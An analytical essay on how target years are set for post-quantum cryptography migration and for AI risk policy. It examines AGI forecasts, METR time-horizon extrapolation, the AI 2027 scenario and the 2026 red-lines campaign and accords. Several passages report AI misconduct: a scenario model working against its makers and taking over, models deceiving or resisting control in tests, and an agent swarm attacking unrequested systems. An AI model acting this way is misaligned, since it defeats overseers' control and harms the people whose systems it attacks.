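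Cloudflare's schedule suggests how long the work takes. The company expects to need ten years, from 2019 to 2029, although it has more expertise than most organisations. After installing new signatures, engineers must switch off the old methods, because an attacker could otherwise force a connection back to them. They must then replace every password and access token that the old system exposed. Each step also depends on suppliers and customers doing their part. A government that started in 2022 and needed a little longer than Cloudflare would finish around 2035. That makes 2035 a reasonable target, though the same reasoning would support 2034 or 2037.

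Physics had more influence on the dates that moved in 2026. Google cited progress in quantum computing, and Cloudflare cited particular estimates. The reason for the White House order's new deadline is less clear. Attackers could already copy data in 2022, so that threat alone doesn't explain why the deadline moved in 2026.

Gidney supports NIST's 2030 and 2035 dates, although he doesn't expect a quantum computer large enough to break current encryption by 2030. "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow," he wrote. His argument is about how much risk to tolerate, and there is no figure for that in any of the official schedules. Based on the survey's figures, an agency that moves its last systems at the end of 2035 accepts roughly a 28 to 49% chance that such a machine arrives first. That risk may be acceptable for a system that controls office lighting, but it would be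 hard to defend for a power grid.

Even the 2030 deadline carries a large risk for long-lived secrets. An agency might send a file under the old encryption at the end of 2030 that must stay secret for ten years. If someone copies the file, it will stay secret that long only if nobody has a quantum computer that can break the encryption before the end of 2040. The experts put the chance of such a machine by early 2041 at 51 to 70%.

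## AI forecasts used as deadlines

AI forecasters first have to choose which event to forecast, whereas quantum computing has a clear test, which is whether a machine can break RSA-2048. Some forecasters ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as a person. Others ask about transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, or about superintelligence, which would far surpass people at nearly everything. A forecast gives the probability that one of these will exist by some year. Before it can serve as a deadline, someone has to decide which event is dangerous and how large a chance to accept that it happens before the deadline.

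### How 2036 became a standard year

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky was deciding how much priority the grant-maker Open Philanthropy should give to AI risk. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of transformative AI within the next 20 years at 10% or more. He held that view with moderate confidence, and was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He gave no reason for choosing 20 years. He had looked at a survey of leading AI researchers but thought most of them had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long, undocumented conversations, especially with three young researchers who were friends of his, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. He wrote that without this estimate AI would probably still have been a focus area, but would have ranked lower.

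In his 2021 report on AGI for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used the year 2036, which is twenty years after 2016, "for concreteness and historical reasons". According to a footnote, using this year throughout made his result easier to compare with Karnofsky's.

Davidson treated each year of AI research since 1956 as an attempt that had failed. Suppose the first year had a 1 in *N* chance of success and *n* years have failed since. In his preferred version of the model, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

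*m* ÷ (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

With *N* at 300, 64 failed years and 16 years to go, the formula gives 4%. The result is 1.5% if *N* is 1,000 and 9% if *N* is 100. Counting growth in researchers and computing power instead of calendar years raised the result. Davidson's overall estimate was about 8%, with plausible values from 1 to 18%. The same formula gives 2.7% for 2030 and 5.2% for 2040, so the calculation gives no reason to choose 2036 over another year. One academic reviewer of the report wrote that the chance of AGI by 2036 was not all that interesting in itself.

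Later work still used 2036. In 2021 Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* compared the probabilities that several forecasts gave for that year: about 20% from a survey of AI researchers, more than 10% from a comparison with the computing power of the human brain, and Davidson's 8%. Karnofsky's own estimate was still "more than 10%", although the original 20-year period had shrunk to 15 years. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a later guide to Davidson's method, also works through the calculation for 2036. Keeping the year fixed is sensible for comparing forecasts, just as climate scientists keep one baseline period. It becomes misleading only if someone reads the year as the moment when AI becomes dangerous.

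Survey designers set years in the same way. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in that period, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The survey's designers chose both the end year and the 10% line, so the result does not show that the experts thought 2030 was especially significant. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the answers, "not an objective threshold", but add that many risk management frameworks would class such a chance over five years as intolerable.

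### Extending the time-horizon trend

The most mechanical way to reach a near year starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

*months needed = doubling time in months × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)*.

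METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time for AI time horizons at 196 days over the long run and about 131 days since 2023. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours, which is 14 times as long, would take 3.8 doublings. At 196 days each, that is 745 days, or a little over 24 months.

| Target horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | Date at 196 days per doubling | Date at 131 days per doubling |
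|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.8 | early 2028 | mid-2027 |
| One working year | 7.4 | early 2030 | autumn 2028 |
| Ten working years | 10.7 | late 2031 | late 2029 |

Because the dates depend on the logarithm of today's horizon, an error in that horizon changes them little. If the true figure was six hours, every date moves back by one doubling time, or four to six months. Such an error is plausible because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest.

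The choice of target task length matters more. Moving the target from a month to a year delays the forecast date by one to two years, and no measurement shows which task length makes a model dangerous. Forecasters who choose one month usually have in mind a system that can take over much of AI research, and that choice depends on a judgment about how research works. The test tasks are also mostly software problems with clear goals, so a model could reach the target and still be poor at running a company or carrying out a conspiracy.

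The doubling time is the other weak point, because it can change. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a median guess of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 had reached half of that by February. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post, predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies spend a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the recent progress.

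If AI systems take over much of the research that improves them, each doubling may take less time than the last. In that case, a formula that assumes a constant doubling time would give dates that are too late.

### Why 2030 looks like a turning point

Another argument for a near-term target year is that companies have been increasing the computing power and research staff behind AI progress much faster than the economy grows, and cannot do so for long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training run costs $10 billion in 2026 and that the cost triples every year. It would reach $810 billion in 2030 and exceed the output of the world economy by 2035, so growth would have to slow before then. Benjamin Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made this case in 2025 and concluded that advanced AI will either arrive by around 2030 or probably take much longer.

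Davidson's model shows why slower growth in computing power would lower the yearly chance of AGI. In one version, each increase of a given percentage counts as another attempt at AGI. If computing power quadruples each year, it doubles twice a year. Once spending levels off, only cheaper chips add to it, and Davidson assumed that these would double it every two and a half years, a fifth as often. If each doubling has a 3% chance of producing AGI, the yearly chance falls from about 6% to 1.2%.

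Davidson placed this slowdown in 2036, the year he had borrowed for comparison, and assumed that spending on the largest system would reach $1 billion by then. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would cost at least tens of billions of dollars and would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Companies have used up the room for spending growth much sooner than Davidson assumed, which is a good reason to expect the slowdown earlier.

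The argument supports a period of several years around 2030 better than the single year. It shows when the yearly chance of AGI should be highest but not how high that chance is. With a 6% chance each year until 2030, AGI would still be more likely to come later. A financial crash could end the growth before 2030, while AI systems that do the work of researchers could keep progress going after companies run out of people to hire. Some writers use the year only as a stand-in. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak of Harvard and OpenAI tells readers that the year could also be 2035 or 2040.

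### AI 2027

Some forecasts arrive at a year through a scenario, which describes the events leading up to it. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with colleagues in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its own models to speed up its research, by 50% in 2026 and by far more after March 2027, when it trains a superhuman programmer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of this programmer, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human engineers working 30 times faster. Later that year, a successor makes a year's worth of progress every week and starts to work against its makers. In one ending, AI has taken over by 2030. The team told 80,000 Hours that they wrote this ending first, asking at each step what would most plausibly happen next.

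Picking the most likely option at each step of a scenario tends to give an early date, because late projects miss their schedules by more than early ones do. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking twelve. Picking the most likely option each time gives a total of 15 months. The chance of finishing that soon is 8%, and the median is 33 months.

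Kokotajlo's own forecasts fit this pattern. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, he gave a median of four years, or 2027, for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought, reports that by the time the team was writing, he regarded 2027 as early but plausible. In 2026 his median was 2030 for AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The definition had also changed, so his forecast did not shift by exactly three years. He considered 2028 the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance that such a system would exist by then. In January 2026 the middle 80% of his forecast for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and his co-author Eli Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165.

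Ord also broke down Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later terms. If no such system exists when the next term begins, the chance that one arrives during that term is about one in two. The same calculation for the following term gives about one in three. The chance therefore peaks in the next term and then falls, which roughly matches the timing suggested by the argument about computing power and staff.

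Few of the people who shared the scenario mentioned any of this. About a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and many news outlets reported 2027 as a firm prediction. Policy writers also cited the scenario as evidence of urgency. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, cite it, along with Todd, for the statement that many experts expect AI companies to surpass human performance at most cognitive tasks "in the next few years". They conclude more loosely that AI smarter than the smartest humans might come in the 2020s or 2030s. Their proposal doesn't need an exact year, because they want governments to start building the means to halt AI development now and use them when there is the political will. The campaigners for international red lines also cited forecasts, but they set a deadline of the end of 2026.

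### The 10% year or the median

Forecasters usually emphasize the median, the year by which they estimate a 50% chance of AGI. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *AI Risk timelines* (2026) that the deadline for a global treaty banning superintelligence should be the year by which that chance reaches 10%. Planning for the median means accepting an even chance of acting too late, which few people would knowingly do if the danger could kill everyone. He compares the situation to astronomers warning that aliens had a one-in-ten chance of arriving within the year, and thinks people would respond to that far more forcefully than they are responding to AI.

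Colbourn puts the 10% year at 2026, based on a combination of forecasting sites and betting markets. He acknowledges that other forecasts would put it at 2027.

Several replies to Colbourn's post question whether the forecasts are about anything dangerous. One forecast counts a system as "weak AGI" if it passes a Turing test, does well on a school mathematics exam, resolves ambiguous sentences and learns an old video game. A commenter pointed out that companies could train a model on exactly these tasks, and that such a model would threaten nobody. Colbourn answered that a single system able to do all of them would be general enough to do AI research, and could then improve itself into a superintelligence. He added that step to his text, but it is a large one, and the forecasts he combined do not give a probability for it.

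Another commenter thought that AGI had less than a 10% chance of arriving in 2026 and, if it arrived, less than a 10% chance of leading to doom, which implies a chance of doom from AGI in 2026 below 1%. By these estimates, a deadline based on tolerating a 10% chance of catastrophe would be much later than one based on tolerating a 10% chance of AGI. Colbourn's rule is cautious partly because he applies the percentage to AGI's arrival and treats the harm as nearly certain to follow.

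His rule also needs to allow for lead time. Even the Montreal Protocol's first freeze took effect almost two years after the signing, and a ban on superintelligence would be harder to negotiate. If such a treaty takes two years, a 10% year of 2026 means governments should have started by 2024. Colbourn says it is already late, but governments cannot plan around a deadline that has passed.

The 10% year also moves. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, every year is the 10% year until it arrives, and campaigners will announce the same emergency annually. Colbourn had already published an earlier version of his argument in 2022. The repetition makes the date awkward to use in public, but it doesn't make the reasoning wrong, since a 10% annual risk adds up to a 41% risk over five years.

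Ord objects to naming any single year. He forecasts when AI will be capable of taking over the world and will at least double the speed of scientific progress. He told Wiblin (2026) that the arrival of such AI is "the deadline for alignment", the point by which researchers must be able to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. In the Forethought essay, he compares officials who choose the most convenient year within such a range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for better evidence is also a choice, since the uncertainty will probably last until the event itself.

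Ord recommends a mix of projects with different lead times. A book, for example, takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book begun now would probably have its effect before then. A government preparing for an emergency should plan for a much earlier date. Ord thinks that governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may be betting on it too heavily.

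A commenter replying to Ord on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* defends planning for AI to arrive early. They give full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They also argue that effort aimed at early arrival achieves more, because the world will have changed less by then and early arrival is more dangerous. This is a reason to plan for an early year even if a later one is more likely.

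### Where the disagreement comes from

The table shows both percentiles. The first two rows are forecasts from 2026, and Epoch AI compiled the rest in 2023.

| Forecast | Year of 10% chance | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2030 |
| Ord | about 2029 | 2038 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | 2025 | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy | 2026 | 2040 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | 2029 | 2059 |
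| Karnofsky | 2024 | 2060 |

The medians are spread over 30 years, but the 10% years all fall between 2024 and 2029. A government that accepted only a 10% chance of being late would have little need to decide which forecaster was right. Some of this agreement is automatic, because forecasters can't assign probability to years that have already passed, which brings the early ends of their forecasts closer together. The two earliest 10% years, 2024 and 2025, have passed without such a system, as should happen nine times out of ten.

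About nine of the 12 years between Colbourn's AI date of 2026 and Ord's of 2038 come from the choice of percentile, since Ord's own 10% year is about 2029. The other three come from differences in what they believe about the technology and how they define it.

An earlier expert panel gave a later date than Ord. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, about two dozen experts gave 2046 as their central date for advanced AI. The superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests, gave 2060. The experts' date and Ord's are both central estimates, so the eight-year gap between them does not come from comparing different percentiles.

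Part of that gap may reflect newer evidence, because the panel answered four years before Ord did and AI has advanced a great deal since. Ord also uses his own definition, which may explain some of the difference. The wording of a question can have a very large effect. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but only in 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so different evidence about AI can hardly explain the 69-year difference.

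The Delphi study shows a similar effect on estimates of harm. Saeri and colleagues note that participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the Delphi experts' estimates, but that the tournaments counted only disasters killing at least 800 million people.

Forecasts differ even when forecasters use the same definition. In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI all estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively. All three had spent hundreds of hours on the subject and had access to much the same public evidence, so the 36-year gap came from how they interpreted it. The gap has since narrowed, as Kokotajlo's forecast is now later and Erdil's is earlier, at 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

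A full published forecast is enough to calculate exactly how much of a gap between dates is due to tolerated chance, which is often the largest share. The shares due to definition and evidence are harder to separate because forecasters seldom answer the same questions. Nobody has the data to separate them for the gap between Ord and the expert panel.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

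The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use such numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they look for a method that could justify a probability of human extinction from AI to someone who doubts it. Insurers can point to past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction or anything like one. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have counted thousands of small ones and understand the physics. No comparable theory exists for AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their judgments differ enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and months of argument changed few minds.

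Forecasters can greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still have an excellent record, so a good record on other questions doesn't settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling them apart. This matters for legitimacy, because a government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, has to explain the burden to the people who bear it.

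The objection is strong against probabilities of extinction but much weaker against forecasts of AI capabilities. A prediction of a 24-hour time horizon by December, for example, can be proved wrong within the year. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers, which would cover Karnofsky's use of his 10% estimate to rank causes for funding. The problem arises when someone combines a testable forecast of capabilities with an untestable estimate of harm and presents the result as one date.

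A common argument is that a government that refuses to name a probability still acts on one. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would prevent a loss of $10 trillion. A government that rejects it as too expensive is behaving as if the chance of that loss were below 0.1%, without having to defend that figure. Karnofsky makes the related point in *AI Timelines* that people who wait for a firm expert consensus before acting rule out acting early on any new danger, including real ones.

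The reply works best for cheap measures. Both tournament medians are above 0.1%, so either would justify spending the $10 billion if it applied to this loss. If the precaution costs $100 billion, the break-even chance is 1%, which lies between the two medians, and the decision depends on which group the government believes. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism then applies in full, because the government has no good way to choose between them. A halt to advanced AI development would cost much more than either example, so those who want one by a particular year have to defend their estimate of the harm as well as their forecast of the technology.

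## International agreements on AI by the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, a group of scientists, former politicians and campaigners asked governments to agree within 15 months, by the end of 2026, on what nobody may do with AI. With less than four weeks left, governments have not done so, although they and the AI companies have issued several weaker statements.

Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* campaign. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations had signed at the launch, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. By mid-2026 the campaign counted over 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief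 scientist, Anthropic's head of information security, the Chinese AI company Z.ai and Jean Jouzel, a former vice-chair of the IPCC. The politicians who signed are mostly former presidents, former ministers or members of parliaments, so few signatories could make commitments on behalf of a government.

### What the campaign asks for

A red line is a ban that holds in all circumstances. Some red lines would limit what people do with AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others would limit what developers build, such as a system that copies itself without human permission or one that its operators cannot shut down immediately. The campaign offers these as examples but does not endorse a particular list, because it wants scientists and diplomats to draw one up.

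Governments have already accepted a few such limits. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour). In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Neither commitment came with inspectors or penalties. The campaign wants an agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

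The end-of-2026 deadline leaves 15 months for a lot of work. A ban needs a definition precise enough to test. The OECD article contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with "power-seeking", which is hard to distinguish from a system's harmless attempts to get more computing power for a task. The article says developers probably cannot prove that today's language models will stay within a given line. It recommends requiring this anyway, as nuclear regulators do when they demand very low failure rates before anyone knows how to build a plant that reliable. The campaign envisions enforcement through a treaty, national laws with licences, audits and penalties, and possibly an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

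The demand can also be read more modestly, to mean that governments should agree on the lines by the end of 2026 and set up enforcement afterwards. The OECD article calls the goal an "international political agreement", which a declaration signed by ministers would satisfy.

### The published reasons for 2026

The campaigners answer the question "Why 2026?" on their website. They argue that AI is improving quickly, especially at programming, and may soon speed up its own development. They point out that some models have already deceived people or resisted control in tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI rate the risk of biological misuse of their own newest models as medium and high, respectively. They also say that experts forecast AI that can spread by itself across the internet, and that the longer governments wait, the less room they will have to intervene, "both technically and politically".

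Fast progress is a reason to act soon, but it would justify a deadline of mid-2026 or the end of 2027 equally well. The warning signs from 2024 and 2025 support the date even less, because if they show that the danger has begun, they don't explain why governments should have until the end of 2026 to act.

The claim that political room is shrinking is harder to judge. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, gave it some support in November 2026 when he said that power was moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Rules become harder to impose if the companies they apply to keep gaining power. But waiting can also open up options. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive or attack anyone and researchers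 could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks current models are worth studying. Political room also did not obviously shrink during 2026, since the heads of several AI companies asked governments to regulate them that autumn. To justify a specific year with this argument, the campaigners would need to show how fast the room is shrinking, and they give no estimate.

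### The forecast of self-replicating AI

Only the forecast includes specific years. The campaign cites a 2024 Google DeepMind paper on safety evaluations and reports that experts expected AI to become able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median of 2027. DeepMind's researchers had tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous abilities and found no strong ones, so the years come from people's judgment about later models, not from the test results. The campaigners do not say how many experts there were, how the question was worded or what probability goes with "late 2025".

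Without that probability, nobody can work out how much risk a deadline of the end of 2026 would leave. If "late 2025" marked a 10% chance, the median fell in the middle of 2027, and the chance rose evenly in between, the chance would be about 37% by the end of 2026. A government that met the campaign's deadline would still have had more than a one-in-three chance of being late, even if the agreement took full effect on the day of signing.

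Even an unusually quick treaty can take more than two years to enter into force. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, one of the AI red lines campaign's precedents, took 29 months. Canada called for it in October 1996, countries signed it in December 1997, and it entered into force in March 1999. If governments opened talks on AI red lines at the end of 2026 and moved equally fast, an AI treaty would enter into force around May 2029, about two years after the median forecast. For it to be in force by mid-2027, talks would have had to start in early 2025, before the campaign existed.

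The mine ban is also an optimistic comparison for an AI treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not join the ban, but it still did much good because many other countries had laid or made mines. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave most of the leading developers unregulated.

The forecast supports acting well before 2027, but it is not a reason to choose the end of 2026 specifically. A campaigner who relied only on the forecast and allowed for lead time would have chosen an earlier date or admitted that it was already too late to get a treaty in place before the predicted events.

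### The diplomatic calendar

The end of 2026 makes more sense as a diplomatic deadline. Most of the steps the campaigners list just below their answer to "Why 2026?" are tied to meetings that were already planned.

- In February 2026, governments could endorse a first set of red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India.
- In July, they could define clear and verifiable lines at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and summarise them in an outcome document.
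- By the end of the year, either someone could initiate a General Assembly resolution that welcomed the red lines and invited negotiations, or a group of willing states could open negotiations on a binding treaty through a joint ministerial statement.

The campaigners also hoped the UN's new scientific panel would publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear. In a later update, they pointed to the General Assembly in September and to France's presidency of the G7, which ends on 31 December 2026.

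Choosing a target year by its scheduled meetings is sensible, because governments can only adopt something at a meeting, and a campaign that names a year without one gives diplomats nothing to prepare for. But the calendar is a reason for 2026 only because the campaign started in 2025. The General Assembly meets every autumn, and a campaign launched a year later could have drawn up much the same list for 2027. The campaigners say plainly what should happen at each meeting, but their answer to "Why 2026?" mentions only the danger, so someone who reads only that answer will think they chose the year based on evidence about AI.

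The last step on the organisers' list also falls well short of their demand for an agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, so a government could complete every step and still miss the deadline. The organisers envisaged that by then negotiations would be starting, or only that work would be starting on a General Assembly resolution inviting them. Resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and this one would not even need to have passed by the deadline. A campaign may have tactical reasons to ask for more than it expects.

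### The slowdown proposal

The early steps do not seem to have gone to plan. The campaigners report holding six workshops in five countries, including one in Delhi during the summit, and contacting diplomats from more than 20 countries, but they do not mention any endorsement of red lines by the governments at the summit. The Geneva dialogue did widen participation. Guterres said that 111 of the countries present had never before taken part in a discussion on AI.

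Most of the movement came in September 2026, starting with the companies. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI developers to slow how fast they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

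Six to 12 months from September 2026 is March to September 2027, close to the median in the forecast that the red-lines campaign cites. Both the event that worried Amodei and the one in the forecast involve AI spreading through other people's computers. The similar timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei gave no probability and described a worry, not a central estimate.

His remedy has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He set no year for any international agreement.

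A slowdown would delay the date when models reach critical levels and give governments more time. Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before then could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. A delay of that length would move the median date from 2027 to 2028 or 2029, about when a treaty made as quickly as the mine ban could enter into force. The match is rough, and it assumes that the slowdown starts before the dangerous model exists.

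Amodei also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent. The easiest item is very close to a red line, which supports the campaigners' view that governments could agree on a short list of bans before anything else.

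OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk backed the essay the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. That concern is fair when a market leader asks for limits, but it doesn't explain why his competitors agreed. Competition for customers and investors was a larger practical obstacle, as was President Trump's resistance to the idea.

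The companies have since taken some steps themselves. In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He also proposed five principles for a law, including a speed limit on self-improvement. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, puts the law's waiting period at 60 to 90 days before a new model may help improve the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days.

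### What governments signed

Nine days after Amodei's essay, national leaders published a statement led by Norway and Finland. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 21 leaders and ministers, two of them Finnish, from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution".

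That institution would set standards, help to verify them, and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". This trigger is the only part of the statement that specifies when governments should act, and it avoids the argument over forecasts. But if a treaty takes two or three years and AI is advancing quickly, a meeting called after the threshold is crossed may be far too late, so the threshold has to be set well below the capability that governments fear.

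Stanciuc listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. Britain, France and Japan later signed a different text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), on 9 November. Its signatories were nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later, President Macron said that the signatories had grown to 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

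At the end of September, President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

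| 2026 | Who signed | Main content | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 20 or 21 countries and the European Commission | Requests for testing, shared standards and a possible UN institution | A request to others |
| End of September | The US president and six companies | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | Voluntary |
| 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies at first | Common evaluation methods, shutdown mechanisms, incident reports | Political commitment |

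None of this meets the campaign's demand. The Paris text comes closest in substance because the developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training. That resembles the red line against systems that nobody can switch off. But the text doesn't prohibit building such a system, and it has no inspectors or penalties of its own.

The September statement comes closest to the smaller step the organisers had pictured, a joint statement by willing states. It would have counted as that step if the signatories had opened treaty negotiations, but they only asked UN members to explore an institution. A General Assembly resolution was still possible in the last weeks of December.

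There is little sign that the date produced these texts. Neither the September statement nor the Paris declaration mentions the end of 2026 or the red-lines campaign. The leaders who signed in September cited AI systems that had recently evaded safety tests and broken into real-world systems, and Amodei also cited an incident. Ozone diplomacy moved similarly after aircraft measurements came in, although its negotiators already had a treaty they could tighten. The campaign may still have helped by getting officials used to the idea beforehand. Its organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop, which would make a list easier to agree on if talks begin.

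### Autonomous weapons by 2026

The UN had already set a 2026 date for one of the red lines on the campaign's list. In his July 2023 policy paper *A New Agenda for Peace*, Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. These weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding. The treaty would ban those that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate the rest. He repeated the date that October in a joint appeal with the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

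The 2026 target most likely also came from the date of a meeting. Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members hold a review conference about every five years. The previous one took place in December 2021, so the next was due in 2026. The year could not have come from a prediction of when a threshold would be crossed, because the weapons were arriving gradually and the objection to them is as much moral as practical. Guterres calls it "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill, an objection that would apply equally in 2024 or 2030.

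A scheduled meeting can be a convenient deadline for a treaty, but the meeting's decision rule can make that deadline hard to meet. Members of the convention decide by consensus, so one country can block a treaty that all the others want. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote avoids this problem.

On 24 November 2026, Guterres told the Security Council that wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting and again urged states to start negotiating a binding treaty, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In 2023 he had wanted states to finish negotiating the treaty by 2026.

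This is discouraging for the red-lines campaign. Autonomous weapons are a narrower subject, diplomats had discussed them for years, and states had more than three years' notice of the date. The campaign gave them 15 months to agree on a much longer list. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because armies want autonomous weapons, and a ban would take an advantage away from the strongest military powers. Few governments want the public to have an AI system that helps make a biological weapon. A ban on that might be easier to negotiate, as Amodei's ranking suggests, but the record gives no reason to expect one within a year.

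### The call for a framework within a year

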